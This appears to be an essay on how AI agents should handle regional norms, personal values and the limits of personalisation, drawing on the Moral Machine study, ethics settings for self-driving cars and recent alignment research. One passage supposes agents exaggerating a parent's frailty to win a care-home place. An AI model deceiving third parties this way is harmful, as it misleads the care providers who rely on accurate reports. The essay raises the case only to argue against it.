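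The philosopher Serene Khader is more cautious about diagnosing adaptive preferences from outside. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that people who seem to endorse their own deprivation have often made a reasonable bargain under bad conditions. For example, a woman might give up a job to keep the support of her husband's family and still want the job. Khader thinks development workers should question preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, but should do so together with the person and be ready to learn that they have misunderstood.

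Suppose a woman tells her agent to get her brother's approval before it sends any job application. She may believe he ought to decide, want to avoid a quarrel, or depend on him for rent. The agent receives the same instruction in each case. It should probably comply, because refusing would replace her brother's control with the developer's. It could also tell her that the law doesn't require his consent, if that is true, and offer to send the next application directly. It should be careful about when it makes this offer, because a brother who reads her messages might punish her for it.

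Her acceptance also covers only what she agreed to. If the agent starts asking her brother to approve her medical appointments as well, it has extended the norm on its own initiative. If she never mentioned him, the agent has no acceptance from her to rely on, only what other women in the region do, possibly because they had no alternative.

Preferences for independence can be adaptive too. A Londoner who can't afford a second bedroom may for that reason say that old people are happier living on their own. An agent that questions the Saudi woman's preference but never the Londoner's would treat its developer's customs as the ones people choose freely.

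### The Moral Machine experiment

Surveys may seem a fairer way to find out which norms a region supports. The largest test of this idea was an online game about self-driving cars, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues launched in June 2016 and describe in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Players saw a car with failed brakes that would kill somebody whether it stayed on course or swerved, and they clicked on the outcome they preferred.

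The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the people at risk, whether they were crossing legally, and whether some of the victims were pets. Players saw 13 dilemmas in a session, 12 of them drawn from about 26 million possibilities. The team collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

The researchers measured each preference by comparing how often players spared one kind of character with how often they spared the alternative, averaging over everything else. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, so in a straight choice between the two, players saved the young about three times in four. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

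The team then took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan and Taiwan, along with Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young was much weaker than the other clusters'.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It had a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and high-status characters, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

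These clusters are a rough guide to anyone's morality. The researchers standardised the scores before grouping the countries, so the clusters show which countries resemble each other but not how much they differ. A country with 101 respondents counted as much as one with 448,125. Japan and Saudi Arabia are in the same cluster, yet few people in either country would expect one set of norms to suit both.

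The results also followed the circumstances in which people live.

| In countries with | Players had |
|---|---|
| More individualist cultures | A stronger preference for saving the larger number |
| More collectivist cultures | A weaker preference for saving the young |
| More wealth and a stronger rule of law | A stronger preference against people who crossed illegally |
| More economic inequality | A stronger preference for people of high status |
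| Better health and survival for women relative to men | A stronger preference for saving women |

### Can a survey majority justify a rule?

The case for using such results is partly practical. Awad and colleagues argue that people won't buy self-driving cars, or accept them on the roads, if they reject the principles behind them. In 2018, a team that included some of the same researchers went further and designed a system to decide new dilemmas by vote. It used Moral Machine data to estimate each player's preferences and counted those estimates as votes.

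The ninth rule of Germany's 2017 ethics commission prohibits any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age. This conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the data. Awad's team say that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but should be ready to explain themselves when a car kills a child it could have saved.

The game's data are a poor substitute for a vote. The players chose to take part, and the researchers warn that they may not represent their countries. The game also treated every character's age and fate as certain, which no real car could do. The original game gave players no option to have the car treat potential victims equally. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that when people had that option, most chose it for features such as sex and social status.

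Even a perfect survey of what most people prefer would not establish what a car should be allowed to do. Suppose 55% of people in one region and 85% in another would save a young person over an old one. A majority vote would give both regions the same rule, despite the difference in their preferences. Old people in both could fairly object that the majority had voted to make them bear the risk.

Social status is an even clearer case. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may influence people's moral preferences. If so, players in unequal countries may have adapted to the inequality around them. A carmaker that followed the local majority would then give poor pedestrians the least protection in the countries where the gap between rich and poor is already widest.

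The four arguments for local norms give such a rule little support. Pedestrians don't plan their day around whom a car would hit, so the coordination argument hardly applies. Playing an online game isn't an act of self-government, and a ban on favouring the rich need not come from a foreign power. Local knowledge does help with illegal crossing, because people in a city with few safe crossings might cross anywhere. An engineer who knew that could make the car drive more slowly there without deciding whose life counts for less.

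## What limits should personalisation have, and who should set them?

A carmaker could avoid following a regional majority by letting each passenger decide how the car treats other people. Similarly, if a region's norms are a poor guide to what one woman values, her personal agent could act on her values alone. But acting on some of her wishes may harm other people. The debate about self-driving cars is a useful starting point because it reduces this problem to a few numbers.

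### A dial for the passenger

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes fitting cars with a dial that sets what the car does when a death is unavoidable. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save other people, and in egoistic mode it does the opposite. In impartial mode, it minimises the number of deaths.

A finer version of the dial gives the passenger's life a weight of x and a stranger's life a weight of 1 − x. For each manoeuvre, the car calculates

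expected harm = weight of the person at risk × probability that they die

and picks the manoeuvre with the lower result. Suppose the passenger sets x to 0.6, so she values her own life at one and a half times a stranger's. Swerving would kill her with 50% probability, and staying on course would kill a pedestrian with 90% probability. Swerving scores 0.30 and staying on course scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, staying on course would score 0.28, and the car would drive at the pedestrian even though swerving was less likely to kill anyone.

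The proposal has a legal advantage. A driver who saves herself by harming a stranger can often plead necessity, because her own life was in danger. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance was never in danger, and in some countries couldn't use that defence. The dial returns the decision to the person whose life is at risk. Contissa's team also think the dial could make people more willing to use the cars. They cite surveys in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in one that would protect them.

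A dial that lets passengers choose how much a self-driving car favours them would need a limit. A passenger who valued her life at 99 times a stranger's would have the car kill a pedestrian for certain rather than accept a 2% risk of dying herself. Contissa and colleagues leave it to legislators or courts to decide how much selfishness to allow. If a manufacturer's dial permitted an illegal setting, they would hold both the manufacturer and the passenger liable. They also expect insurers to charge selfish passengers more.

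### Why everyone might choose the selfish setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal ethics settings in self-driving cars would leave everyone worse off, and that the state should require all such cars to minimise harm. As Bracanović explains in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, they reasoned that people willing to sacrifice themselves for a larger group would notice selfish passengers taking advantage of them, and would eventually switch to selfish settings too.

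Pan (2022) gives a worked example in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides about their article. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in either car. In a dilemma, one person dies if the cars minimise deaths, and 1.5 people die on average if the cars protect their own passengers.

We can work out the risk to one traveller, Johanna, if we assume that one car carries one person and the other carries two, that everyone in one of the cars must die, and that each car is equally likely to decide which. The settings then differ only when the car carrying one person decides, since the car carrying two saves its own passengers under either setting.

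| Johanna's setting | Her risk of dying if everyone else minimises deaths | Her risk of dying if everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Protect her own car's passengers | 17% | 50% |

Johanna is safer with the selfish setting whatever the others do. But the same is true for each of the others, and if everyone chooses it, each person faces a 50% risk instead of 33%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

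Some of the assumptions are doubtful. One is that Johanna cares only about her own survival, though this may be close to the truth, since Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of people would sacrifice a child to save themselves. Another is that she is as likely as anyone else to have company in the car. Someone who always travels alone would die in all of these dilemmas if every car minimised deaths, but in only half of them if every car were selfish, so the mandatory rule is against her interests. If both cars carried one person, one of them would die under either rule, and selfish cars would cause no extra deaths.

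The case for a mandatory setting also assumes that the selfish one is free. If insurers charged enough for it, Johanna might choose the other one without a rule. It assumes, too, that people will use self-driving cars. If a mandatory setting put them off and they kept driving themselves, the extra crashes could kill more people than the rule saved.

Crash dilemmas are rare, but personal agents could create the same conflict between individual and shared interests every day. Suppose ten families want the last place in a care home, which goes to the applicant with the greatest need. An agent that exaggerates a father's frailty moves him up the list. If all ten agents exaggerate equally, the order stays the same, but the home can no longer tell how much help its new resident needs. A rule requiring all ten agents to describe applicants truthfully would then benefit even the families it restrains.

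### Wishes an agent should refuse

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, suggest that John Stuart Mill's harm principle could permit any personalisation that harms nobody else. Taken literally, this would let an agent do very little, since booking a doctor's last appointment harms whoever wanted it next. It makes more sense to limit how the agent gets the user what she wants. The agent may book the appointment before someone else does, but it shouldn't invent an emergency to get it. It may look for a carer who speaks her father's dialect, because he has to talk to the carer, but it shouldn't reject carers because of their religion.

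Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) set such limits for cars. It banned distinctions between victims based on personal features and ruled that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who aren't involved.

*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) reports that a German law of 2021 adopted the ban on weighing personal features but had no rule on whether a car should save the larger group. A 2022 decree, issued after a Mercedes representative said the company's self-driving cars would put their owners first, forbids cars from ranking other people's safety below their occupants'. This would seem to cap x at 0.5 on Contissa's dial, so passengers could give other people's safety more weight than the law requires, but not less.

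Legislators can't apply the ban on personal features to agents word for word, because an agent that arranges care has to know that the father is 84 and unsteady on his feet. They would have to specify which features may affect which decisions. The daughter's agent may use his age to estimate how much help he needs, but a care home's agent shouldn't use it to decide that his complaints matter less.

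Bracanović objects to both personal and mandatory settings for self-driving cars. He argues that both use some people merely as a means of saving others, and that a majority vote wouldn't make this right. He would build cars with no rule for choosing between lives. Kirchmair objects to this kind of proposal because a car that stays on course may leave the larger group to die. An AI agent can hardly avoid having a rule for choosing, since it can't pick one care home out of twelve without some way of ranking them.

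### Three tiers of limits

Some wishes are harder to judge. Suppose the father has dementia and has started to wander at night, and his daughter asks her agent to find a carer who will lock his bedroom door. If the agent arranges this, it may help her to imprison him. If it refuses because its developer forbids any restriction on an adult's movement, the developer has decided a question on which families, doctors and legal systems disagree. An agent that serves any wish will harm other people, and a company that sets the limits alone can reduce that harm only by imposing more of its own values on users.

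Kirk and colleagues divide the decisions among three tiers: the law, companies and users. The law sets the outer limits on personalisation, for example by prohibiting incitement to genocide. Within those limits, each company sets its own, based on its ethics, strategy or profits. Users decide whatever is left. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that no lower tier can override a higher one, and that the company supplying the model must enforce the legal limits. A company that builds an application on the model can add restrictions but can't remove any.

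In the case of the locked door, the law might require a doctor's authorisation. The company could add a rule that its agent always suggests a door alarm first. The daughter would decide within those limits.

This approach works well for most of what people want, since nobody should need a company's permission to prefer morning flights. It helps less with hard cases, because it specifies who may set a limit but not what the limit should be. The 2023 version acknowledges that it doesn't fully specify which restrictions belong in which tier, and that anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly available model without a company's limits.

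The framework gives the law the most authority and the user the least, which is awkward when the law enforces a regional norm. If the law requires a guardian's consent, for example, that rule outranks the wishes of a woman who rejects it. Kirk's team mention international rights frameworks alongside national law, but they don't explain what a company should do when the two conflict. The middle tier offers a partial answer, because it lets a company set stricter limits than the law and decline to sell an agent that enforces guardianship.

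### Four ways of choosing the values

Somebody still has to decide what goes in each tier. A company can decide, as OpenAI does in its *Model Spec*, or a state can, as Germany did for cars. Users can also choose for themselves, and *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that lets them. A developer can also ask the public, as OpenAI did in a consultation described in its *Collective alignment* (2025).

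| Who chooses | Working example | Who can override the choice | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | OpenAI's *Model Spec* | The company itself, and legislators | A few people with commercial interests decide for millions |
| The state | Germany's rules for self-driving cars | Parliament and the courts | The same powers can impose a ruler's or a majority's norms |
| The user | Watson's selectable constitutions | The developer, through limits that users can't change | Other people may bear the cost |
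| The public | OpenAI's consultation | OpenAI's internal reviewers | The organiser picks the questions and can reject the answers |

A company that sets the limits itself can correct a bad rule quickly, and it knows its system better than outsiders do. But very few people take part in shaping the model. Kirk's team criticise a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which the ratings of typically fewer than 100 people shape a model for everyone. A company can also withdraw its promises, as OpenAI could with its red lines on localisation.

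A state has a better claim to set these limits if voters can replace its government and courts can strike down its rules. Germany's commission had 14 members, including a former constitutional judge, a bishop, executives from two carmakers and the head of a consumer federation, and it published its reasoning. Kirchmair still finds its position on saving the larger number of people confused. Legislators then left that question open, which he thinks gives carmakers a lot of freedom to answer it themselves.

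### Constitutions from a menu

In Watson's prototype, one program does the task and a second, the "superego", checks each plan before the first carries it out. The user selects "constitutions", sets of rules for things like a vegan diet or material suitable for schools, and sets how strictly the agent must follow each, from 1 to 5. A universal ethical floor applies whatever the user selects. Users can also share constitutions and adapt other people's. If somebody had written suitable constitutions, the daughter could set "a parent's independence" to 5 and "family duty" to 2, and the agent might then look for evening carers before relying on her.

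Watson and colleagues report that the superego cut harm scores by up to 98.3% on standard tests of harmful requests. With Claude Sonnet 4, it refused every harmful task in one test. This is good evidence that the floor all users share works, but not that the constitutions they choose do, because the tests don't measure whether an agent correctly follows, for example, a user's vegan diet. A program that refused everything would also get a perfect score on harmful tasks, so the superego's record on ordinary requests matters just as much.

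The strictness scale is also hard to interpret. A setting of 0.6 on the car's dial has an exact meaning, but it isn't obvious what a 3 for a dietary law should mean when a meal either contains pork or doesn't. The constitutions could also contain stereotypes. If one stranger wrote the "traditional Korean family" constitution, it might be no more accurate than a regional default, although a user who had picked it would at least know it was there. Choosing also takes work, and Kirk's team warn that minorities may have to do the most adapting, because the defaults fit them worst.

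### Asking a thousand people

For its 2025 consultation, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the ranking. The GPT-5 Thinking model then ranked the same answers according to the *Model Spec*. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

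That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a random ranking would score 50% if agreement means preferring the same answer out of two. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's resemblance to people rather than from public support for the document.

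The participants had no power over the outcome. Researchers and a model turned the disagreements into proposals, and after internal review OpenAI adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. Nobody checked the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its order of authority, so the public has the least influence over the rules that nobody can override. The company itself acknowledges most of these weaknesses, including the concern that a heavily automated process may not be legitimate enough.

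Participants in the consultation also judged the answers separately, without deliberating. A panel on elder care could let daughters, fathers and paid carers question one another before voting. It would be slower and more expensive, and the organiser would still choose whom to invite.

None of the four methods suits every decision. The daughter should decide how to spend her own money and time. The law should determine whether a carer may lock her father's door, because he needs protection that doesn't depend on her or on a company. Defaults for users who haven't stated a preference seem best suited to public deliberation, since many people live with them without having chosen them.

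### Three kinds of pluralism

Any consultation will find disagreement, and a developer then has to decide how a model should reflect it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The daughter would see home help, a care residence and a move into her home, with the case for each.
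- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects whatever perspective somebody specifies, such as her own or a particular religion's.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% of people in her region would take a parent in, the model would recommend that 70% of the time.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but Sorensen and colleagues say its randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control, as it does when an agent arranges somebody's care. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that personalisation is a form of steerable pluralism. Personalisation requires somebody to decide which perspectives are off limits, and broad labels such as a nationality can hide differences among the people they describe.

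Overton pluralism suits the stage before a decision, when the agent shows the user her options. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests two measures of how well a model does this:

coverage = supported views that the model shows / all supported views

validity = supported views that the model shows / all views that it shows

Suppose families seriously consider four arrangements for an ageing parent, and an agent shows five, three of which are among those four. Its coverage is 75%, because it shows three of the four arrangements families consider, and its validity is 60%, because three of the five it shows are ones they consider. A developer who measured only coverage could raise the score by having the agent list every arrangement it can generate. Someone also has to decide which arrangements count as supported, and a regional majority could exclude the one the daughter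 wants.

This approach may not need a very large system, since *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives. But an agent can book only one arrangement, so it could first show the full range of reasonable options and then follow the daughter's perspective once she has made it clear.

### Showing which values decided

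Users also need protection when an agent applies the values, whoever chose them. The agent could record and show the user whether each important consideration came from an instruction, a past choice, a regional norm or a default. A care plan might carry the note "No evening carer: assumed that family would be there, based on region", which the daughter could correct in seconds.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted something similar for cars, with a stored record of whether the driver or the system was responsible at any given time. Recording this is simpler than recording values. Software can accurately cite a rule in its instructions or a note in a user's profile, but it can't cite a norm that the model learned in training, and a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. A neat explanation could therefore give the daughter false confidence. Reading a note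 on each of forty choices would also be nearly as tiring as answering forty questions. The agent should probably explain only the choices that matter most, and mark a source as unknown when it can't verify it.

### Asking at the right moment

An agent could also ask the user before making a choice that depends on values. The best evidence on when to ask comes from a privacy experiment first reported in October 2025. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people in the United States use an agent that wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. The participants first gave the agent real personal information, including details they didn't want the others in the chat to know.

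The researchers divided participants evenly among nine versions of the agent, one for each combination of data access and approval rule. The agent had access to all of a participant's information, only the non-sensitive part, or none. It sent every message without asking, asked for approval of every message, or asked only when a separate model detected a possible leak.

Participants whose agent had all their information scored 2.07 points higher on privacy concern and 0.97 points lower on trust than those whose agent had none. An agent that asked only about possible leaks reduced concern by 0.79 points and raised trust by 0.49 points compared with one that asked every time. It also weakened the effect of personal data on concern and trust. An agent that never asked did not differ significantly from one that always asked.

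People also felt more in control when the agent asked selectively than when it asked about everything. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval wear people out.

People can feel in control of an agent and still miss its mistakes. With the selective agent, 68% of participants correctly identified whether it had leaked something, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who approved none. With about 150 people in each group, chance could easily produce a six-point gap. The more worrying result is that 38% of the people who approved every message got this wrong. The detector raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed 61 leaks, about 16% of the total.

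The task was short and simulated, and it didn't involve a conflict of values. A medical detail in a message is much easier to detect than an assumption about family duty, and Borah's team found that models are poor at recognising which customs divide people. Limited delegation also depends on the agent recognising which choices to ask about. If it misses a value-laden choice, it may act on a norm the user doesn't want, and if it asks about too many harmless choices, she may start approving everything. Greater trust could be a drawback if it led her to stop checking an agent that still missed one leak in six.

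### Appeals and loyalty

Asking the user doesn't help people who aren't users, such as the father or a carer whom the agent rejects. They need to be able to appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. For example, an agent could tell the father a week before it gives notice on his flat, although the care home may give his room to someone else during that week.

Appeals could require few staff. If a government's agents made a million decisions a year, people appealed 2% of them and each appeal took half an hour, the work would occupy about six full-time employees. Appeals could also benefit people who never make one. The German commission thought an independent public agency should learn systematically from cases involving automated cars, and an appeals office could do the same with the cases it handles. Fifty similar complaints might reveal a norm that the developer didn't know about.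 But people are only likely to appeal if they know that an agent made the decision and feel able to object.

A duty of loyalty, which trustees and lawyers already owe to the people they serve, would deal with conflicts between the user and the developer. It would stop a developer from ranking care homes by the commission they pay, but the developer would have to replace that income. A 3% commission on a £20,000 care contract is £600, or £50 a month over a year. Charging the user that much might be fair, but some families couldn't afford it and would lose the agent altogether.

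Loyalty can also make an agent worse for everyone else, since a car is most loyal to its passenger on the egoistic setting. Lawyers, who face a similar problem, may argue hard for a client but may not lie to a court. An agent could have the same limit, bargaining for its user while still describing her father's condition truthfully. If the law forced it to act against her, it should at least tell her, unless the law also forbade that.

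### Outside audits

A single user can't verify most of this. An outside auditor could send an agent pairs of requests that differ only in the user's country, but would need many of them. The auditor would need about 1,600 requests from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in care-home bookings between 50% and 55%. The auditor would also have to repeat the tests for other languages and family types, and after every major update.

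Counting bookings can also miss the values behind them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed organisations' own policies when making decisions. In one field, models that differed greatly in how well they followed the policy still reached similarly accurate decisions. Two agents might both book home help for most families, one because the parents want independence and the other because home help is cheap. Their bookings would differ only when the price rose. A good auditor would therefore change the price, the distance and the parent's wishes one at a time, and see which changed the booking.

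Personalisation makes audits harder still. *Personalisation within bounds* warns that regulators will struggle to oversee a system that keeps adapting and behaves differently for each user. An agent that an auditor tests with invented profiles may behave differently after a year with a real family. Auditors could examine records of real use instead, but these would contain details of a family's illnesses, debts and quarrels. If auditors relied on volunteers, they would probably hear least from people who reject a local norm and don't want their relatives to find out.
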